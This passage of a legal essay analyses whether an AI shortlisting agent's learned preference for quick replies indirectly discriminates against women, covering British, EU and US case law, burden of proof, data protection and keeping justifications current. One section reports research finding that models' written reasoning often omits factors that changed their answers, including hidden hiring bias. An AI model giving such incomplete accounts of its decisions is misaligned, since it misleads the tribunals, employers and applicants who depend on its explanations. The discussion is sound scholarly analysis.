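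These figures do not prove that the two options are equal, but a claimant does not need that proof. The company has to show that its preference was reasonably necessary, and it cannot show any benefit. Even if the full seven-point difference were real, the agent without reply times would still find about 280 appointable people for the 102 jobs the company fills each quarter. The company's best remaining argument is that an appointable/not appointable rating hides differences among good candidates, but it would need evidence that its best recruits are quick repliers.

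The current agent's nine-point gap between men and women is far too large to put down to chance. Without reply times, the gap falls to 1.8 points, which chance could easily explain. Hiding reply times also costs nothing and gives 36 more women an interview each quarter, with no detectable loss of quality. The mother therefore has a strong case on necessity.

The claimant would need the work-sample test only if the company could not hide reply times, perhaps because its supplier's software did not allow it. The test would then be the only alternative. It would cost £18,000 a quarter and lead to 41 more women being invited, at about £440 each. The company could not reject the test merely because it costs money. It could argue that its budget is tight, and a tribunal would compare the cost with what the company already spends on recruitment. The two-point gain in appointable candidates is within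 the margin of error, so the claimant could not rely on it to show that the test pays for itself.

But once the company hides reply times, a later claimant who demanded the work-sample test would probably lose. The company would have to spend £18,000 a quarter to invite five more women, or £3,600 each, and she might not be able to show that any disadvantage remained.

### Weighing the harm that remains

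If no reasonable alternative exists, the tribunal compares the harm to the group with the importance of the aim to the employer. Lady Hale sent Mr Homer's case back partly because the lower tribunals had never made that comparison. She noted that he had kept his job and grade and was missing only the extra benefits of the top grade. These were chiefly a higher final salary and so a larger pension. The tribunal had to consider whether the employer needed to deny him those benefits.

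Judges have no formula for this weighing. Lord Nicholls, in a passage quoted in *Lax*, said that the more serious the disparate impact, the more cogent the justification must be. In *Allonby*, Lord Justice Sedley said a tribunal must at least critically evaluate whether the employer had a real need, consider how seriously the measure affects women, including the claimant, and decide whether the need outweighs the effect. Observing that any sound business decision will affect some group more than another is not enough.

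The mother lost the chance of a job, which is worse than missing a higher grade, as Mr Homer did, but less serious than losing an existing job, as Mrs Lax did. Across the group, the agent invited 90 fewer women than men in one quarter. If, contrary to the figures above, hiding reply times cut the appointable share from 62% to 45% and the company had no other option, the preference would have a real benefit. But without it the company would still find about 230 appointable people for 102 jobs, so the preference would mostly save interviewing time, and the harm looks greater. If the jobs were on an emergency helpline where a slow answer could be fatal, and reply speed reliably predicted speed at work, the same nine-point gap could well be proportionate.

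AI can make the weighing harder because there may be several disadvantages to weigh. Banks and colleagues point out that a system can select members of each group at similar rates, make mistakes about each group at similar rates, or give scores that mean the same thing for each group, but typically can't do all three, so reducing one disparity may increase another. They find little guidance in American law on how to choose, and the British cases offer little more. Section 19 does at least focus on the disadvantage the claimant has identified, which for the mother is the lower rate of invitations.

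### When the remedy discriminates

With reply times hidden, men get 36 fewer invitations a quarter, and some of them may complain that the company changed its agent to help women. But reversing an unfair rule nearly always leaves somebody worse off. Lord Hope answered a similar objection in Mr Homer's case, saying that an employer can't justify age discrimination simply because ending it would put others at a disadvantage unrelated to their age.

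But the remedy must not select people by sex. Lady Hale gave the example of London Underground, whose new rosters for train drivers disadvantaged women because they were more likely to be single parents. The solution was to make arrangements for single parents of either sex. The company can likewise hide reply times for everyone or give everyone until the next evening. If it gave the extra time only to women, or added points to women's scores, it would discriminate directly against men, and the Eastleigh pool case shows that a good motive would not be a defence. Lord Mance raised a similar worry about exempting everyone near retirement from the degree requirement, since younger staff might also have had enough skill and experience to do without a degree.

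British law has a narrow exception in section 159 of the Equality Act, which lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group who is as qualified as the other candidate, provided the employer has no policy of doing so. An agent programmed to break every tie in favour of women would be applying such a policy, so the exception would not cover it.

Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that many technical remedies are unlawful. Designers can adjust the training data, the training process or the results until groups have similar outcomes. Poe considers this preferential treatment if the groups differ in the outcome being predicted, and compares it with four rulings of the EU Court:

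- In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs where women were under-represented. The Court held that this went too far.
- In *Marschall* (1997), a German state had a similar rule for promoting teachers, but a man could still win if something specific to him tipped the balance. The Court allowed it, provided that every candidate had an objective assessment.
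- In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a guarantee that qualified women would get an interview in fields where they were under-represented.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a Swedish university appointed a woman to a professorship ahead of a better-qualified man. The Court rejected the rule that permitted this.

Poe writes that a fairness-adjusted system undervalues some people's qualifications and overvalues others' before anyone compares two candidates, so it never makes the objective assessment that made the rule in *Marschall* lawful. This is a serious objection to systems that adjust scores by group, but it does not apply to a company that stops using reply times. Poe counts the voluntary removal of neutral criteria that disadvantage a group among the milder measures of positive action, and the new version of the agent treats every applicant alike. Poe's argument also depends on the unadjusted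 prediction being a measure of merit. The shortlisting agent predicted the recruiters' approval, and correcting a biased target is not the same as favouring a weaker candidate.

The uncertain cases lie in between, where a company compares several versions of its agent and chooses one because women do better under it. If the versions perform equally well and none uses an applicant's sex, the choice seems closer to *Badeck* than to *Kalanke*, since nobody gets automatic priority or loses to a less qualified person. If the company accepts noticeably weaker candidates to close the gap, the choice is closer to *Abrahamsson*.

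The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a more favourable view of corrections in a 2023 ruling requested by the dating app Breeze. Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm gave people with darker skin or non-Dutch origins a smaller chance of a match, and asked whether it could correct this. The Institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent its algorithm from discriminating. The ruling conflicts with Poe less than it seems to, because a dating app does not rank people by their qualifications, so nobody with a better claim to a match loses it, and the EU rulings that Poe relies on concerned jobs. It does undermine any general claim that a company must leave a skewed algorithm alone. An employer could rely on it with some confidence to remove an unjustified preference, but with much less confidence to raise one group's scores.

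### "Business necessity" in the United States

In the United States, even if the employer proves that a practice is job-related and a business necessity, a claimant under Title VII can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer with less discriminatory impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This means a claimant with no access to the model usually has to identify the alternative, whereas in Britain the company has to deal with alternatives as part of its own defence.

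Black and colleagues trace how this happened. After *Griggs* in 1971, some courts required employers to prove that they had no acceptable alternative. In 1975 the Supreme Court remarked in *Albemarle Paper v Moody* that the claimant could show one, and lower courts made this the standard third step. On 5 June 1989 *Wards Cove* made the claimant's task harder. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, without explaining what that law was. Black and colleagues argue that this leaves room to require employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives, which federal guidelines had asked for in 1978. Model multiplicity strengthens their case, because if a fairer and equally accurate model nearly always exists, it makes little sense to call the original one necessary when nobody looked for an alternative.

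The doctrine has proved useful against unvalidated tests. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) recalls a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although many had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, until 2025.

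Banks and colleagues describe how the Trump administration has since attacked disparate impact law in several ways. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop using it in enforcement and to explore whether federal law could override state protections. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Only the government could have enforced those provisions, because a 2001 Supreme Court ruling had barred private claimants from doing so.

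In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two opinions. One concluded that the Commission's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. Under that opinion, disparate impact would remain only as a way of detecting probable intent to discriminate. The other concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, creates no disparate impact liability. Neither opinion binds the courts, and the Title VII opinion can't override *Griggs* or the 1991 statute.

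The larger risk for employers comes from trying to correct a disparity. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated against firefighters who passed a promotion exam when it threw out the results because white candidates had done better than black ones. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v Callais*, the Court narrowed the circumstances in which voting rights law calls for electoral districts drawn with race in mind. Banks and colleagues fear that judges will extend this reasoning to an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and, to reduce it, retrains the model or switches to a slightly less accurate one.

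Others read the cases more narrowly. Burrows considers *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned deliberate racial redistricting and Title VII protects workers of every race. Banks and colleagues themselves note that New Haven discarded the results after candidates had studied for months. On that reading, an employer that compares versions of an agent before a recruitment round and then uses one for everybody is much safer than an employer that reruns the round because it dislikes the shortlist.

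Claimants can also rely on state law, as with the California claims in *Mobley v Workday*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* lists a $2.5 million settlement that the Massachusetts attorney general reached in 2025 with a student loan company over its use of AI and other consumer protection violations. State officials can bring such cases without the federal agencies' permission, but they would lose much of that power if an attempt to override state law succeeded.

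## Proving it when no one can explain the system

Most of the evidence on the four questions is in the company's files, which the mother may never see. The company may not understand its own agent, and if neither side can say why the agent rejected her, the outcome can depend on who has to prove what.

### Two stages of proof

In EU law a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate. Kogovšek Šalamon (2026), vice-president of Slovenia's Constitutional Court, explains in *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law* that the rule makes up for the fact that the employer usually has the documents and statistics while the claimant has very little. The EU Court developed the rule in equal pay cases, and directives have contained it since 1997. No judgment fixes how strong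 the claimant's facts must be. Advocate General Kokott argued in 2012 that demanding a high degree of certainty would make the rule practically redundant.

Section 136 of the Equality Act is the British version. If a tribunal could decide from the facts, in the absence of any other explanation, that an employer broke the Act, it must find that the employer did so unless the employer shows otherwise. Section 19 separately requires the employer to prove justification. The mother therefore has to prove that the agent applied the two-hour preference and that it disadvantaged women as a group and her personally, but after *Essop* she does not have to explain why women reply later.

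The mother can't pass the first stage just by pointing out that nobody can testify about why the agent rejected her. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postal worker born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs with his employer and claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail did not call any of the people who had rejected him to testify. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to count their absence against Royal Mail, and that the worker still had to prove facts that pointed to discrimination.

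If she also claims direct discrimination and passes the first stage, the company must show that the protected characteristic had no more than a trivial influence. The Court of Appeal set this requirement in a ruling quoted in a 2006 appeal judgment on BAILII, a free online law library. The third-quarter breakdown by reply speed would help the company show this, but it would not help to justify the preference.

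### *Danfoss* and the pay system that employees could not follow

The leading case on opaque systems is the European Court of Justice's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), known as *Danfoss*. The Danish company Danfoss added individual supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and length of service, among other things. Employees knew their total pay, but not which criteria the company had applied to them or how much each was worth. A trade union brought a case for two women, but could show only that men in their wage groups earned 6.85% more on average than women. The arbitration board hearing the case asked the Court who had to prove what.

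The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employee in such a system can show only an average difference, so requiring more proof would leave her without effective protection. The Court also expected the ruling to change employers' behaviour, because an employer defending itself would have to explain how it had applied its criteria and would "be forced to make his system of pay transparent".

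The Court then considered what the employer could justify:

- If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, it was neutral between men and women. If it still systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misapplied it, because it was "inconceivable" that women's work should generally be less good. The employer could not justify the criterion in that sense.
- If "mobility" meant adapting to variable hours and places of work, it could disadvantage women because they more often had household and family duties. The employer could justify it by showing that adaptability was important for the employee's specific tasks.
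- Training could also disadvantage women, and the employer could justify it in the same way.
- Length of service needed no special justification, because it goes hand in hand with experience.

The company could try to describe the two-hour preference in either of the first two ways. It might say that the agent picks the best applicants. But if the agent's standard keeps selecting fewer women, a tribunal following *Danfoss* would suspect a fault in the standard before it suspected that the women were weaker applicants. Or the company might say that reply speed shows who is available in the evening. This is more honest, but the company would then have to show that evening availability matters for the job, which it can't do for daytime shifts.

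The argument about quality is weaker in recruitment than in the Danish case. The Court was comparing people who already did the same work, whereas applicants choose whether to apply, so the men in any one round may really have more relevant experience. An employer can try to prove such a difference, but it would need evidence from outside the agent, because the agent's own ratings can't show that it rates people correctly.

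### A system its owner cannot read

In *Danfoss*, the court assumed that the employer could explain its pay system. The ICLR law report, *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), describes the supplements as based on criteria "known only to employer". Nobody at the company using the shortlisting agent knew the agent's criteria. Applying the ruling to such a system puts pressure on the employer to investigate, because it cannot disclose criteria it does not know.

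A defence that let employers escape liability by proving that the agent developed the bias by itself would remove most of the protection against indirect discrimination. An employer might call liability unfair in that case, but the definition of indirect discrimination does not depend on intention, so an employer that never chose the rule is in much the same position as one that chose it innocently. The defence would also reward companies for knowing as little as possible about their agents.

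The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by June 2026, builds on *Danfoss*. If an employer breaches the directive's transparency duties, for example by refusing to give workers pay information, it must prove that it has not discriminated, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. The directive's preamble describes *Danfoss* as having shifted the burden even if the worker had not shown a presumption of discrimination. That overstates the judgment, which still required a gap in average pay.

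LDO's *Algorithms artificial intelligence and discrimination report* (2025), published by Norway's equality ombud, argues for a similar rule for algorithms. An organisation that skipped required assessments or failed to be open about its system would have to disprove discrimination. This seems sensible for agents, because the penalty would depend on whether the company did its checks, not on how complex its model is. But it is only a proposal, and the directive covers pay, not shortlisting. The mother must still show that women did worse.

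A company can also try to divide the system into parts that each look harmless. Dr Enderby, a speech therapist in the National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year, while a senior pharmacist whose job she said was of equal value earned £14,106. Nearly all speech therapists were women, and most pharmacists were men. Her employer argued that the two rates came from separate negotiations, neither of which discriminated. In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that this did not justify the difference, because an employer could otherwise avoid the equal pay rules by negotiating separately.

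The shortlisting agent depends on the supplier's model, the company's instructions, the notes and the recruiters' ratings. The company might test each of these separately and find no discrimination. By analogy with *Enderby*, that would not justify the 90 fewer invitations that women received in the third quarter.

### What Deliveroo failed to prove

In December 2020 a court in Bologna applied the burden of proof to an algorithm used by the food delivery company Deliveroo. Riders booked their shifts through an app, and those with the best statistics chose first. One statistic, reliability, fell if a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. Trade unions argued that the ranking punished riders for striking. The court found indirect discrimination, treating support for a strike as an expression of a protected belief.

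Deliveroo's rule was neutral because it penalised late cancellations whatever the reason. That was also its flaw, since it treated a rider who was on strike, ill or caring for a child like one who did not turn up. The system did make exceptions for riders injured on the previous shift and for faults in the app, so Deliveroo could have allowed for other reasons. The company did not show how the algorithm calculated the statistics, and the judge held that this ruled out a closer examination. The court awarded the unions €50,000.

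The ruling is an Italian first-instance decision with no authority in Britain. The system was also simpler than an agent, and the riders knew roughly what it measured. But the judge could decide the case without understanding the calculation, because the unions had shown a rule that would probably disadvantage a group and the company did not explain the rest.

### What a claimant can find out

A claimant who cannot get figures may not reach the first stage. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank's website that refuses a customer a loan. The customer cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women.

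EU discrimination law gives people who suspect discrimination no general right to the other side's information. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, applied twice to a German company looking for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason, and she asked to see the file of the person it had hired. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was not entitled to know whether the company had hired anyone. But an employer's refusal to give any access to information could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also take into account that the company had not interviewed her even though it did not dispute her qualifications.

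The mother could therefore ask the company how many men and women the agent invited, and use any refusal as evidence. A refusal alone would probably not be enough, since the Court listed it alongside other facts. In Britain she can also ask a tribunal to order disclosure of relevant documents once her claim is under way.

The mother needs to ask about the version of the agent that denied her the interview, because the current version may no longer have the preference that led to that decision. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a case in which campaigners needed the current version instead. They asked the French family benefits agency about its risk-scoring system, and it released the code of earlier models, but not the current one, along with a partly blacked-out list of variables.

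Data protection law gives her another route. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Two rulings of the EU Court have made these rules more useful.

The first, *SCHUFA* (2023), concerned a German credit agency whose score led a bank to refuse a loan. The agency withheld the details of its calculation and argued that the bank had taken the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would not have owed an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know the logic. A supplier whose agent scores applicants could be in the same position as the agency if recruiters nearly always follow the scores.

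In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

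That form of explanation suits an agent because the company can produce it without examining the model's internals. To tell the mother what would have happened if she had replied at seven o'clock, it can rerun her application on the saved version with that reply time. Judging by the third-quarter invitation rates, the earlier reply would probably have made a large difference. But the explanation covers only her own case. It tells her the rule and how it applied to her, and she still needs figures for women as a group.

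*Regulating algorithmic management in the EU* (2022) describes how data protection and anti-discrimination law together make automated decisions "documentable and contestable". It also argues that workers' representatives are well placed to exchange information and bring claims. The Deliveroo case supports this, since the unions could see a pattern across many riders. Rejected applicants, however, rarely know one another and usually have no union at the company that turned them down.

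### The AI Act and the British rules

The EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems that log events automatically. Deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to December 2027 for hiring tools.

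Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and its main elements. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant may not be able to use it before December 2027 either. Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on data protection law.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's general restriction on automated decisions, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits where it uses special category data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The rules apply where there is no "meaningful human involvement", so they would still cover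 a company whose recruiter approves every rejection without looking at it.

The mother can therefore ask for information about her rejection and for a person to reconsider it. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* do not bind British courts. The change does not weaken section 19. An automated decision that data protection law permits can still be indirectly discriminatory, and offering human review to the few applicants who ask for it would not justify the rule for the others.

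### The evidence file

The company bears the burden of justification, so it needs to collect the evidence before anyone complains. For the shortlisting agent, the file would contain the following:

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions | Dated copies of the model's version, instructions, tools and notes, with the dates each was in use | Which rule applied to the claimant |
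| Decision logs | Every application, reply time and result, including rejections | Whether the agent followed the rule, and whom it affected |
| Group figures | Men and women considered and invited under each version | The size of any disadvantage |
| Audits | Test applications, number of runs and all results, including bad ones | Whether the agent reacts to sex, reply speed or both |
| Aim and benefit | Staffing targets set at the time, and results of any trial | That the aim was real and the rule serves it |
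| Alternatives | Each option tested, its results and cost, and the reason for rejecting it | Necessity |
| Approvals | Who decided to keep or change the agent, when, and what they had seen | That somebody weighed the harm |

Most of these records are easy to keep while the agent is running but impossible to recreate later. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a discrimination case can take longer than that to reach a hearing.

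The dates matter because a company may be tempted to produce a reason that fits. Selanec (2025), in *Distribution of Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law*, concludes from the early EU cases that an employer must produce evidence of the factors it used, not just a reason that could have explained the result. This is compatible with *Seldon*, in which the UK Supreme Court let a law firm put its aim into words after the event, because a company may state its aim late as long as the criteria it defends are the ones the agent applied. For example, it can say for the first time in court that it wants staff who stay, but it can't claim that the agent chose people for their experience if the logs show that it chose them for replying quickly.

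A company may also want to keep bad audit results from the other side. In *Mobley*, an American magistrate judge let Workday withhold bias tests because its lawyers had curated them. But an employer that has to prove justification can hardly ask a tribunal to rely on tests it refuses to show.

### How far to believe the agent's own account

An agent can usually produce a fluent explanation of its decisions. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company might offer this text to a tribunal as a record of why the agent rejected someone. Research gives good reasons to be careful about relying on either.

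Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the study used exam questions rather than job applications. But in the realistic hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models' interview rates for different groups differed by up to 12%, yet the written reasoning contained no sign of bias.

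Silence in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a tribunal thinks it as likely as not that the agent relied on reply speed. Suppose also that an agent that relied on it would mention it a quarter of the time, and an agent that did not would never mention it. If the reasoning does not mention reply speed, the probability that the agent relied on it becomes

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

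It has fallen only from 50% to 43%. If the reasoning does mention reply speed, on these assumptions the tribunal can be certain that it made a difference. Real models can also mention factors that made no difference, but a written admission still deserves much more weight than a denial or an omission.

Tribunals already face this problem with human witnesses. The 2006 judgment on BAILII records an employment tribunal's remark that witnesses can be more convincing when they are unaware of their own bias. A tribunal can question a recruiter and compare the answers with other evidence. It can question an agent too, but the answers may change with the wording, and the version answering may not be the one that made the decision. The agent's account is therefore best used to suggest tests to run on the saved version.

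### Does opacity make the defence impossible?

If a company must explain its rule and nobody can explain a language model, it might seem that no company could justify an agent's decisions. A German ruling gives this worry some support. According to DLA Piper's *Equal pay* (2024), the Higher Labour Court of Baden-Württemberg held that an employer could rebut a presumption of pay discrimination only if the court could understand the criteria for the difference in pay.

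But a court can understand a criterion without understanding the mechanism that produced it. A fire service can justify a fitness test by showing that people who pass it do the job better, without explaining why some people are fitter than others. The company can do the same with the two-hour preference. It can state the rule in a sentence, measure its effect by changing reply times, and run a trial to test whether it predicts how long recruits stay. None of this requires access to the model's internal workings. If the mother challenges a whole policy version instead, the company can compare the recruits from that version with those from other versions.

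Some companies will be unable to defend themselves. If nobody saved the version, or the agent considered only forty applicants, the evidence may not exist. If the mother has passed the first stage, the company then loses because it bears the burden of proof. This is harsh on a small employer that bought a product in good faith, but someone has to bear the risk of uncertainty, and the employer chose the agent and could have kept records or withheld reply times from it. The first stage also protects employers. As Selanec notes, an Advocate General in *Meister* saw it as a balance that lets victims assert their rights but stops cases from resting on their assertions alone.

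### Does a validation report make it too easy?

The opposite worry is that a company will simply hand over a validation report in which the supplier describes its tests and concludes that the system predicts good performance. Without the data, the claimant can't challenge the report, and the tribunal doesn't have the expertise to do so.

EU law lets employers rely on some criteria without detailed proof. Mrs Cadman, a manager at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, earned £35,129, while four men in the same pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183. The men had served longer, and women there had shorter service on average. In *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that length of service is generally a suitable way to reward experience, so an employer need not prove this for each job. But if the worker produces evidence that raises "serious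 doubts", the employer must prove that it is suitable for the job in question.

A company could not rely on a validation report to give its agent's two-hour preference the same starting advantage as length of service. The Court accepted length of service because experience generally helps people do their work better, and that reasoning applies to any employer. Nobody has comparable general knowledge about evening replies. In *Danfoss*, the Court treated training less generously than length of service, requiring the employer to show that it was important for the specific tasks, and the case for reply speed is weaker than the case for training.

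Even if a tribunal gave the report some initial weight, the mother could raise serious doubts without an expert of her own. She could ask whether the supplier tested the agent with the company's notes, whether "good performance" meant more than recruiters' approval, and whether the tests included people the agent would have rejected. The answer to the first question alone would be damaging, because the shortlisting agent formed its two-hour preference after the supplier's tests.

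## Keeping the justification valid as the policy changes

Evidence that justifies one version of the policy goes out of date as the agent writes new notes and the pool of applicants changes. The company needs to know as of what date a tribunal will examine the rule, and how to tell when its evidence no longer fits.

### The date that counts

In 1985 the British government raised the service employees needed to claim unfair dismissal from one year to two at firms with twenty or more staff. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in May 1991 after about fifteen months, so a tribunal refused to consider their claims. They argued that the rule discriminated against women, who were less likely than men to have two years' service.

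In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered whether to assess the rule on the facts of 1985, when the government made it, or of 1991, when it stopped the two women from claiming. The court held that a rule must comply with equality law "at all relevant times". A national court may therefore need to check whether a rule that was lawful at the start is still lawful when somebody applies it to a particular person, and it may use statistics collected in the meantime.

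In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had the necessary service. The Court did not think this looked like a "considerably smaller" percentage of women, its usual test. But it accepted that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period.

Each year from 1985 to 1991, the gap was between 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points. When the case returned to Britain, three of the five House of Lords judges in *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000) considered that enough to require a justification. Lord Slynn disagreed, finding it odd that a rule which did not discriminate in 1985 should do so in 1991, when women were doing slightly better relative to men. One answer, from Lord Nicholls's reasoning, is that seven years of similar figures are stronger evidence than one.

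Lord Nicholls then asked whether the government had been justified in introducing the rule and, separately, in keeping it for six years. The benefits a government hopes for may never appear, so a measure that was "lawful when adopted, may become unlawful". A government whose rule turns out to disadvantage women must monitor it and review it regularly, and the greater the disparity, the more diligent it must be. By 1991 there was no evidence that the rule had created jobs. He still accepted the justification, and the two women lost, because the government could wait a reasonable time for results and then needed time to act.

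An employer can't rely on being allowed six years to see whether a rule works. Lord Nicholls gave governments a broad discretion that British tribunals do not give employers. The effects of a national employment law also take years to appear, whereas the company can count its invitations every week. The company might ask for a year to see whether quick repliers stay longer. But the government was waiting for a benefit it had predicted, and nobody at the company had predicted anything about the two-hour preference.

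Lord Nicholls was describing a government's duty. For employers, the UK Supreme Court said only, in *Essop*, that a wise employer will monitor how its practices affect different groups and try to remove any disparity while still getting the result it wants. Section 19 doesn't separately require monitoring. But a tribunal judges the justification as of the day the agent rejected the mother, and the agent may have had a different preference when last year's evidence was gathered.

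### A pay scale in transition

The leading British decision on a changing rule is the UK Supreme Court's ruling on prison chaplains' pay. Mr Naeem began work at Bullingdon prison in 2001. He was paid by the hour because the Prison Service thought it had too few Muslim prisoners to put Muslim chaplains on salaries. He joined the seventeen-year pay scale in October 2004. In April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Christian chaplain who had started on the same day with the same appraisals would have earned the same as Mr Naeem.

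The Prison Service was shortening the pay scale in stages, with an eventual target of six years. A chaplain who joined in 2009 needed nine years to reach the top, and existing chaplains moved up faster to keep pace. A government pay freeze interrupted the process from 2010. The employment tribunal found that a new chaplain needed at most six years to become fully experienced.

The employment tribunal accepted that the Prison Service needed an orderly transition and held that the remaining disadvantage was justified. The Employment Appeal Tribunal thought the tribunal should have considered faster remedies, such as backdating Mr Naeem's length of service, giving him an extra increment at the start, or holding back rises for people higher up the scale while improving the position of those lower down. The Prison Service had already made an adjustment for its psychotherapists in an equal pay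 dispute.

Lady Hale agreed that the speed of the change mattered. If another approach would remove the disadvantage sooner, the employer's steps go further than necessary. The employer has the burden of proof, but a claimant has to challenge its assertion that it could do nothing else, and the tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that somebody suggests. Mr Naeem still lost, because what the Prison Service could have done was a question of fact, and an appeal court could not reopen it just because the first tribunal had not explored it fully. A claimant who thinks an employer could have corrected its agent faster should therefore bring the evidence to the first hearing.

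Lady Hale called this "a particular and perhaps unusual category of case". It depends on the employer moving towards a system that reduces the disadvantage. The gap between men and women in the agent's shortlisting grew every quarter, so the company can't defend those quarters as stages in a transition to such a system.

The reasoning does fit the period after the company discovers the preference. Suppose the company asks its supplier for a new version and keeps using the old agent for the three months until it arrives. A tribunal following Lady Hale would ask why the company did not hide reply times from the agent at once, or give the applications back to the recruiters for one round. If the supplier's software made a quick change impossible, that is a real constraint, like the pay freeze, but the company still has to show that it chose the fastest route available.

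If a claimant challenges the company's procedure for updating an agent whose policy never stops changing, a tribunal can ask whether that procedure tends to reduce disadvantages and whether a different procedure would reduce them sooner.

### Freezing the agent, updating it in steps or letting it learn

The simplest procedure is to freeze the model, instructions, tools and notes after the last round of tests. The company's evidence then continues to describe the agent it uses, and the company can reproduce any decision later. Freezing protects against new preferences in the agent, but not against changes in the people who apply. Researchers use the term fairness drift for changes over time in a model's effect on different groups, which sometimes occur even though nobody has altered the model.

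Suppose the frozen agent keeps inviting 48% of quick repliers and 3% of slow ones, as in the third quarter, and the company starts advertising on websites for parents. The share of women who reply within two hours falls from 40% to 30%, while the men's share stays at 60%. The agent now invites 16.5% of the women (0.30 × 48% + 0.70 × 3%) and still invites 30% of the men. The gap has widened from 9 to 13.5 percentage points.

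The information that reaches a frozen agent can change too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarms. If the first system's supplier recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, the second receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has altered it. A shortlisting agent that relies on another company's CV-reading tool has the same weakness.

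Decisions also change people's behaviour. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, cite research showing that treating groups equally today does not necessarily protect the disadvantaged group in the long run. If mothers hear that they are unlikely to get an interview, fewer may apply. The invitation rates could then stay the same while the number of women interviewed falls, so the company should also track how many people in each group apply.

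If the company updates the policy in steps, the agent may propose changes, but the company releases them only after a review. It can run the old and new versions on the same saved applications and compare whom each would invite, and every version has a start date and an approval on file. Frequent releases make gaps harder to detect, however, because each version is used for fewer applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying each quarter, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5.5 points over a quarter at the usual significance level. If it releases a new version every month, it has the same chance only for gaps of more than nine points, about the size of the third-quarter gap.

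Continuous learning is useful when conditions change quickly and every decision soon yields a result, as in spam filtering, because the agent can correct a mistake before a quarterly review would have caught it. Recruitment doesn't have these advantages, because the company learns which hires stayed only after a year and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. With continuous learning, the company would also have to justify a rule that may have existed for only a few days.

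Stepped updating therefore seems the best default for shortlisting. The company can still let the agent learn things that do not affect who gets an interview, such as how to phrase its messages. That boundary needs care, because an agent that learned to send the evening message at half past seven instead of nine would change who could answer within two hours.

### Inviting people in order to learn

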